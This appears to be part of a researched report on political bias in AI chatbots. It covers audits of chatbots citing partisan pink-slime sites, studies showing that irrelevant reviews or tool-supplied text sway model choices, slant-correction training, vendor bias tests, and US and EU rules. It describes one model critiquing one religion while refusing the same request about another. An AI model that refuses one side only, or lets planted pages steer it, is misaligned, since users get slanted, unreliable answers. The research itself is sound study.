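| Grok | 7 | 29.2% |

With so few questions, most of the ranking could be due to chance. Claude and Gemini, for instance, are only two answers apart. But the gap between ChatGPT and Grok is probably too large to be due to chance.

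The analysts based their questions on subjects the sites had covered, so every question had at least one partisan page that might match it. The 48.2% figure therefore doesn't show how often chatbots cite such sites in election answers generally. The audit also counted citations rather than errors, and a chatbot can cite a partisan page for something true. But in 13 answers (7.7%), the response itself cited only pink slime sites, and any other sources appeared only in a list at the end.

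Only 81 of the 168 answers cited a pink slime site, so the disclosure rate should be based on those 81. The chatbots disclosed the partisanship in one of them, which is still only about 1%.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. These shares add up to exactly 48.2%, so apparently no answer cited sites from both sides. The analysts suggest that the gap may be due more to the left-leaning sites posting more often than to any political bias in the chatbots. This is plausible, because every extra page is another chance to match a query. Researchers could test it by comparing left-leaning and right-leaning sites that published the same number of stories about a race.

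NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results because it sells a browser extension, for $4.95 a month, that shows its ratings of news sources inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Novaknown points out that Politico did not independently replicate the audit, and that the audit did not measure whether voters believed the answers. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 13% of US adults said they used chatbots to get news.

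The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes an earlier, broader study in which Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. The study found that 90% of their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Because the figure combines these three kinds of failure, it doesn't show how often one-sided sources were to blame.

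### Sixteen stories about one candidate

An NPR investigation in October 2026 found another network of supposed local news sites, which mostly promoted Democrats. Smith (2026) describes it in *ChatGPT Caught Citing Fake News Sites Boosting Democrats*, written for the conservative blog Legal Insurrection. In one test, ChatGPT was asked which candidates in Michigan's 4th Congressional District cared about affordability. It put the Democrat Sean McCann first and said he had the "most detailed published affordability plan". Its sources included the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, which had published only 16 stories, all about McCann. The people who run the network remain unidentified.

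ChatGPT's statement about McCann could be true. If a site publishes 16 stories about one candidate's policies and record, and nobody does the same for the other candidates, his plans may well be the most detailed that a search can find. A voter could then think he cares more than the other candidates when he has only had more publicity.

### Better results on foreign falsehoods

Chatbots did much better in a test that NPR and NewsGuard ran in July 2026. It used 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them. For each story, the researchers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Six chatbots with web access debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time on average. They left false stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, while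 the AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than both.

These results don't contradict the midterm audit. The July test measured whether the answers were right, while the September audit measured which sites they cited. The subjects also differed. NewsGuard had written a fact-check of every foreign story, and other journalists had probably debunked many of them too, but few people would fact-check a flattering article about a congressional candidate.

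State-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed than in those where it succeeded. The sources may have misled it, or the stories may have had little reliable coverage, which would have made Claude more likely both to cite a state-aligned site and to get the answer wrong.

Google told NPR that people rarely ask questions like the test's in normal use and that many of the "failed" answers included useful context and links. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. Anthropic said it designs Claude to note when sources conflict or have a particular viewpoint.

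### Which posts models pick

Even when the available material is balanced, a model can add a slant if it chooses which items to use. Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) measured this with social media posts in *Polarization by Default*. They gave GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash random sets of 100 posts from X, Reddit or Bluesky and had them pick the top ten. The models saw only the text of the posts, not who wrote them or how popular they were. A classifier scored each post's polarisation from 0 to 1.

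| Platform | Average score of all posts | Increase among chosen posts | Share of the possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.45 | +0.199 | 36% |
| Reddit | 0.82 | +0.103 | 57% |
| Bluesky | 0.80 | +0.095 | 48% |

Pagan and colleagues describe the effect as strongest on X, but the posts from Reddit and Bluesky already scored so high that their scores could not rise much. The effect was largest on Reddit when measured as a share of the possible increase.

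The increase also varied with the instructions. It was 0.231 when the researchers asked for posts that would provoke thought or debate, and 0.149 when they asked for informative ones. With the plain instruction "Rank these posts", it was 0.208, so leaving out a goal did not produce a neutral selection.

The polarisation scores may partly measure whether posts discuss public affairs, so part of the result could be a preference for such posts over personal chat. Each platform's average score is close to its share of posts about news and social concerns, which was 44.6% on X, 82.3% on Reddit and 77.5% on Bluesky. The researchers used the same type of classifier for topics and polarisation, and the models also preferred news to posts about daily life.

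On X, the models also favoured posts by left-leaning authors. These authors wrote 17.9% of the posts in the pool but about 27% of those chosen, while the share by right-leaning authors fell from 43.4% to about 39%. The paper says this inverts the pool's political composition, which is an overstatement because right-leaning authors still wrote more of the chosen posts. The models had no information about who had written the posts, so they must have responded to the content or wording. Preferences from training can therefore influence which outside text a model selects.

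Chatbots don't usually choose among 100 posts, but some social media feeds now use AI models in a similar way. X uses Grok to rank posts, and Bluesky has launched a tool based on Claude that builds feeds from users' descriptions. These systems may also factor in popularity and users' interests, which the experiment left out.

### Reviews that should not matter

A page in the prompt can sway a model's decision even if it contains nothing relevant. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, gave five open models 24 shopping tasks in which the correct answer was the cheapest product that met every requirement. In one task, a shopper needed a charger of at least 65 watts. The correct choice cost 49 Australian dollars, while the other charger cost 44 but supplied only 60 watts.

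Before each task, the model read three reviews of one of the products. The reviews covered topics irrelevant to the requirements, such as packaging and the tone of customer service. Consumer reviews give a distorted picture of what buyers think, but even a perfectly representative set should have made no difference here.

Praise for the worse product and criticism of the better one, taken together, more than doubled the probability of choosing the worse product. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points. The separate results for all four kinds of review are more surprising:

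| Product reviewed | Change after praise (points) | Change after criticism (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Better product | +0.2 | +2.4 |
| Worse product | +19.2 | +17.1 |

*Changes in the probability of choosing the worse product.*

Criticising the worse product made the models choose it more often, by almost as much as praising it did. Any mention of a product may make a model more likely to choose it, but that can't be the whole explanation, because reviews of the better product did not make the models choose it more often. The main effect was larger when the worse product failed a requirement (13.5 points) than when it only cost more (8.1 points), so the errors were not limited to close calls.

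Zheng and colleagues also used real Reddit comments, in tasks with no correct answer. In one, a fictional person had to decide whether to buy a home or keep renting. Across the housing tasks, replacing a comment favouring one option with one favouring the other changed the probability of choosing an option by 55.5 points. The change was 39.9 points for wind versus nuclear power and 27.8 for remote versus office work.

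Commercial models were at least as easy to sway in a set of workplace decisions. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the less cautious option 40.8% of the time when it read nothing beforehand, 0.7% after it read about failures at other organisations, and 82.7% after it read about successes. These shifts aren't clearly mistakes. If new procedures often fail elsewhere, an arts centre has some reason to test its new way of folding greeting cards on ten sets before making all eighty. The shopping tasks are better evidence of error, but Zheng and colleagues ran them only on open models.

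In the main tests, the extra text came in a user's message. In a smaller test on the workplace decisions, the researchers presented it as the output of a software tool, which is closer to how search results reach a model. Four of the five open models still shifted in the expected directions.

### Overnight changes and later training

A slant that comes from retrieved pages can appear or vanish without any change to the model. The hot-dog claim took less than a day to reach Google's answers. After NPR told Microsoft which questions had produced bad summaries, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had already updated some of its responses. An audit of such answers can therefore go out of date. A slant learned in training, such as the one from China's scripted news, doesn't disappear when the original articles go offline.

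Retrieval bias is also easier to trace. Researchers can ask the same question with web search turned off, and if the slant disappears, the retrieved pages probably caused it. If they have access to the full prompt, they can remove one page at a time and see when the answer changes. Ordinary users see only the citations, which may not include every page the model read.

The same page can also affect a model later, through training. According to NPR, Wack and other researchers found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once they are in its training data. Stories from pink slime sites could get into training data in the same way.

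## Attempts to correct an inherited slant

Anyone correcting a model's slant must first choose a standard for its answers. The answers could match the evidence, the public's views or the make-up of the population, or they could treat each side equally. These standards often conflict.

### Four kinds of balance

Whether childhood vaccines cause autism is a question of fact, and they don't. Whether to build a new rail line is a question of values. In a hypothetical country, 20% of adults think the vaccines cause autism and 60% want the rail line.

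| Aim | Do vaccines cause autism? | Should the rail line go ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Match the evidence | "No" every time | No single answer, though evidence can settle points such as cost |
| Match the public's views | "Yes" in 20% of answers | "Yes" in 60% of answers |
| Treat both sides equally | Half of each answer for each side | Half of each answer for each side |

Giving both sides equal weight is reasonable for the rail line but misleading about vaccines. Matching public opinion on vaccines would mean telling one person in five something false. The makeup of the real population matters mostly for pictures and stories about people. An image generator that matched the US workforce would show women in 92% of its pictures of hairstylists, while one that treated the sexes equally would show them in 50%.

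People also disagree about whether a left-leaning default is a fault. In the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), President Trump argued that ideological agendas built into models can distort the quality and accuracy of their answers. A lean could also influence elections. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 935 voters in which short conversations with language models reduced stated support for Trump among about 20% of his supporters.

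According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly perceive some of the most popular models as left-leaning. A small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral, and more users trusted them. Hall suggests that companies could adjust their models based on these perceptions. This is risky because users may also see an accurate answer as slanted if they dislike it.

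Others argue that part of the lean reflects evidence. If one party's voters reject a well-established finding more often, a model that states the finding will seem to favour the other party. Phan and colleagues cite research in which training models to be truthful made them lean left. That fits the argument, but the examples used to teach truthfulness could themselves be slanted. Evidence also can't fully explain a lean on questions of value, such as how large the welfare state should be.

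A third group thinks complete neutrality is impossible. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, argues that bias is inherent in the data and design of all AI systems. Ceron and colleagues give the example of a page describing a country's tax system, which may seem purely informative but becomes arguably ideological with a slight shift towards the system's inefficiencies. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity don't get a perfect score on its own bias test. Still, some models can be much less slanted than others.

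### Rebalancing, filtering and documenting the data

Changing the training data would address the slant at its source and might not require removing much text. In Ceron and colleagues' sample of Olmo 3's main corpus, 18,196 of 473,837 documents leaned left and 10,260 leaned right. Deleting 7,936 left-leaning documents, or 1.7% of the sample, would make the two groups equal in size.

Balancing a corpus by deleting documents is difficult because classifiers miss some of the slanted ones. On a small test set drawn from training data, Ceron and colleagues' classifier caught 81% of the left-leaning documents and 89% of the right-leaning ones. In a hypothetical corpus of 200 left-leaning and 100 right-leaning documents, a classifier with those rates would find 162 and 89. If a developer deleted 73 of the 162 to make the labelled counts equal, the corpus would still contain 127 left-leaning documents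 and 100 right-leaning ones.

Balancing the overall totals can also worsen the imbalance on particular topics. The largest gun-control cluster in the Olmo 2 sample already had 234 right-leaning documents and only 98 left-leaning ones. Randomly deleting 40% of the left-leaning documents would reduce the 98 to about 59.

Balanced data doesn't guarantee balanced output either. GPT-2 wrote more right-leaning articles after Wang and colleagues trained it on a balanced set.

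Ordinary quality filters seem to change the political mix very little. The more strictly filtered corpus used to finish Olmo 3's pretraining has 1.66 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, compared with 1.77 in the main corpus. Corpora from different developers also have similar stances, so Ceron and colleagues suggest that differences in data selection may have only a limited effect on a corpus's politics. But those developers weren't trying to balance political views, and a filter designed to do so might work better.

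The best evidence on whether correction works, and whether it makes models less capable, comes from further training of finished models. Elbouanani and colleagues found that training on encyclopedia articles could largely erase models' greater receptiveness to left-leaning users. Graham and colleagues found that training GPT-4.1 on partisan examples barely affected its performance in mathematics. They were adding a slant, but their result suggests that removing one need not make a model less capable. Speer made word embeddings less biased without reducing accuracy. None of these experiments tested rebalancing a whole pretraining corpus.

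Documenting training data can help outsiders find the source of a slant, though it doesn't change the model. Ceron and colleagues could count political documents only because the developers had published the corpora, and the researchers want policymakers to require more openness about data. Companies' own descriptions can be too vague to show which newspapers or forums a model learned from. Hickok quotes the one for GPT-5, which lists public information from the internet, data from partners, and material from users and human trainers.

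### Training a model to treat both sides alike

Phan and colleagues trained a finished model to treat opposing sides consistently, without changing the original data. They see bias as inconsistency, so someone who dislikes all animals equally isn't biased against cats. In their main example, GPT-5.5 gave a ten-point critique of Christianity on request, but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered to criticise particular doctrines or movements instead. Each answer might be defensible alone, and the bias becomes clear only when the two are compared.

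The test uses 50 pairs of subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or the grocery chain Whole Foods and the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel. The researchers asked models how good, bad, right or wrong each subject is, in five different wordings, which gave 1,000 matched comparisons. GPT-5.5 then judged the answers on two measures:

- *Sentiment Consistency* compares the tone and framing of the two answers. The judge looks for 38 techniques, such as hedging facts that favour one side or burying its arguments in the middle of a paragraph.
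- *Helpfulness Consistency* measures how directly and fully the model answers.

The researchers use both measures because a model could do well on either one for the wrong reason. A model that hedges every answer treats both sides alike but is of little use, while one that argues whatever the prompt requests is helpful but can give manipulative answers.

The name of the second measure is misleading, because the judge scores each answer separately and the researchers average the scores. If a partly helpful answer counts as half, a model that fully helps one side and refuses the other would score 50%, the same as a model that partly helps both sides.

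The training used about 1,000 prompts, based on political topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. Half the prompts asked the model to explain how good or bad a policy, movement or person is. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored each answer for helpfulness. Refusals lost four points, and the most helpful answers gained two.

The other half were requests to "Tell me about" a topic. For each topic, Gemini had already written two sample answers, one with a subtle left-wing slant and the other with a subtle right-wing slant. It then placed the trained model's answer on a five-point scale between them. An answer earned four points for balance at the midpoint, two if it was one step away and one at either end. The researchers multiplied these points by three if the answer was helpful, by one if it avoided taking a position and by zero if it was broken.

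| Answer | Helpful | Fence-sitting |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 12 | 4 |
| Slightly slanted | 6 | 2 |
| Strongly slanted | 3 | 1 |

The model therefore received the highest reward for a balanced, helpful answer, but a helpful answer with a slight slant received more than a balanced one that avoided the subject. The researchers never rewarded the model for making two of its answers match. They expected consistency to follow from bringing every answer close to the midpoint.

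They trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning. It overtook every commercial model in the study on both measures.

| Model | Sentiment Consistency (%) | Helpfulness Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5 | 95.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4 | 87.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5 | 72.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3 | 64.3 |
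| GPT-5.5 | 38.0 | 76.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2 | 71.5 |

One of the five test wordings is almost the same as the helpfulness prompts used in training, which could have given the trained model an advantage. But the model improved on all five wordings. Its score also rose from 82% to 98% on the paired-prompt test from Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), which uses very different wordings. Other judges all ranked the model first, but gave it lower scores for Sentiment Consistency. The lowest was 45.2%, from DeepSeek V4 Pro.

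### What else the training changed

On Anthropic's test, the model's refusals fell from 4% to zero. Fewer refusals help a student who needs the best case for each side, but they could also help someone who wants propaganda. However, the model became less one-sided by one measure, as the share of its answers that mentioned opposing views rose from 39% to 43%.

The training was meant to change how the model presents political subjects, but it also moved the model's policy preferences towards the centre. On a scale where simulated versions of Joe Biden and Donald Trump scored −9.4 and +9.7, the model moved from −8.1 to −5.0. Phan and colleagues note that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily where most people would agree. They suggest that developers could instead aim for the views of a representative citizens' assembly, a small, randomly selected group that discusses policy and makes recommendations.

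The model's choices also gave more equal weight to people's lives in a test that forced it to choose between outcomes for different groups. Before training, its choices gave the lives of every non-white group much less weight than those of white people. The average distance from equal weight fell from 1.58 to 0.52 on a logarithmic scale, or from a factor of about 38 to about 3.3. This is an improvement, but it shows that about 1,000 political prompts can change behaviour that the researchers weren't trying to change. The published tests don't show whether the model lost ability in areas such as mathematics or coding.

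The biggest weakness is the definition of balance. If Gemini's left-wing sample answers are mild and its right-wing ones are extreme, the midpoint between them will be to the right of centre. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model would inherit any such imbalance. They checked that the two sample answers were clearly different, and 97.6% of Gemini's pairs passed, but this doesn't show that both were equally far from the centre. Li and colleagues, who trained models to write fairer review summaries, could measure balance against the reviews themselves, but a request for information about gun control has no such baseline.

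Equal treatment makes sense only if the two subjects are comparable. One test pair matches systemic racism with rugged individualism, although the first is a claim about how society works and the second is an ideal. Phan and colleagues count "false balance" between strong and weak arguments as a form of bias, but a model could still score well by using the same tone for both subjects in a mismatched pair. Correction can also go too far, as when Bharadwaj and colleagues' counterexamples made preference models penalize lists too heavily.

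The method can't identify the source of a slant, because it rewards the same answers whether the slant came from web pages, example dialogues or human ratings.

### The companies' own tests

OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation used about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The wording of each five ranged from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, for example, the charged liberal wording included the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative wording included a claim that the country "is being invaded".

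GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test, graded every answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political view
- repeating and intensifying the user's political language
- expressing political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than another
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

OpenAI reported a 30% improvement in bias scores for GPT-5, but the older models' scores were already low, at worst 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. All the models did well on neutral or slightly slanted questions and worse on emotionally charged ones. Charged liberal questions had a stronger effect than conservative ones.

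That difference is the clearest sign of a political lean in OpenAI's results, because a model that went along equally with angry liberals and angry conservatives would score poorly overall without favouring either side. The main evaluation covered only American English. OpenAI also left out answers that relied on web search, so the test can't detect a slant from one-sided pages that ChatGPT reads while answering.

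Anthropic's November 2025 test was larger, with 1,350 pairs of opposing prompts on 150 topics. The tasks included writing a persuasive essay or a funny story. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers in each pair were equally helpful. It agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the pairs in a sample, while human graders in a similar test agreed with each other on 85%. High agreement between models may partly reflect shared biases, so it doesn't prove they are better judges than people.

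The graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4, which had the lowest score (66%). Anthropic explains in an appendix that GPT-5 sometimes accepted answers that sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

Phan and colleagues later ran the same test on newer models, with GPT-5.5 as the grader.

| Developer | Anthropic's results, 2025 | Phan and colleagues' results, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
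| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 91% |
| xAI | Grok 4: 96% | Grok 4.3: 53% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 95% | Claude Opus 4.7: 90% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 89% | GPT-5.5: 90% |

The two sets of results aren't strictly comparable. Anthropic used a different grader and tested Claude and Grok with their system prompts, the standing instructions that a company puts before every conversation. These differences could explain part of Grok's fall. Anthropic also corrected one of its figures on 24 November 2025, raising the share of Sonnet 4.5's answers that acknowledged opposing views from 28% to 35%.

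Anthropic tries to make Claude even-handed through both training and its system prompt. Since early 2024, it has rewarded answers that fit certain character traits. One is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is to avoid writing political propaganda. Avoiding it would sometimes require the kind of refusal that Phan and colleagues' training penalised.

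A system prompt can change a model's output without retraining. When Phan and colleagues added Anthropic's public system prompt to Claude Opus 4.7, the model treated the two sides more alike but answered less fully. Sentiment Consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, while Helpfulness Consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

Newer models aren't always more consistent. The average of Phan and colleagues' two measures was 40.8% for GPT-4, 64.7% for GPT-5, 43.0% for GPT-5.2 and 57.2% for GPT-5.5. A company's results for one model may therefore be a poor guide to the next. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the training data was balanced, because post-training or a system prompt could hide a slant the base model learned.

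### Rules on neutrality and disclosure

Trump's executive order of July 2025 set two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. The models must give truthful answers and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, and they must be neutral and nonpartisan. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, quotes the order's ban on manipulating answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order's critics and supporters could easily disagree about whether singling out DEI is itself neutral.

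Under the second principle, developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless users ask for them or can easily see them. A slant learned from ordinary web pages may not count as intentional, but the model could still violate the general requirement to be neutral.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) explains how agencies should apply the principles. Sellers must provide a policy on acceptable use, guidance for users, a way to report biased answers, and a summary document about the model, system or data. Agencies can also ask for more, including system prompts, details of training that affected factual accuracy, and the results of bias tests such as paired prompts. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The guidance expires in December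 2027 unless the office extends it.

These disclosures may reveal little about where a model's slant came from. Hickok points out that the guidance doesn't ask companies to name their data sources and lets them evaluate their own products. Agencies have to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and most leading developers already had contracts.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, has since adopted its own contract clause, effective from 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that, after objections to the draft, GSA removed the ban on partisan judgments and most mentions of "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to design and train models that prioritise accuracy and objectivity. They have seven days to report any major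 change that substantially increases bias.

The clause partly addresses Hickok's complaint about self-evaluation, because the government can run its own tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". These tests still can't trace a slant to its source without the training data. The clause defines a "Fully Open Model" as one whose training datasets the public can inspect, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, but it doesn't require agencies to buy such models. The Pentagon was stricter. On 20 October 2026, it told its buyers that complying with the White House's principles was mandatory and gave them standard wording for contracts.

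Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, as CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data* explains. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for what to include. This rule doesn't require the training content to be politically balanced.

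A summary could show that a developer relied heavily on one kind of source, which the American rules might not reveal. But researchers can't use it to search the text or count the opinions in it, as Ceron and colleagues did. Even a complete list of websites might not make an important source obvious, since most of the Chinese state wording that Waight and colleagues found was on sites not known for government content or news.
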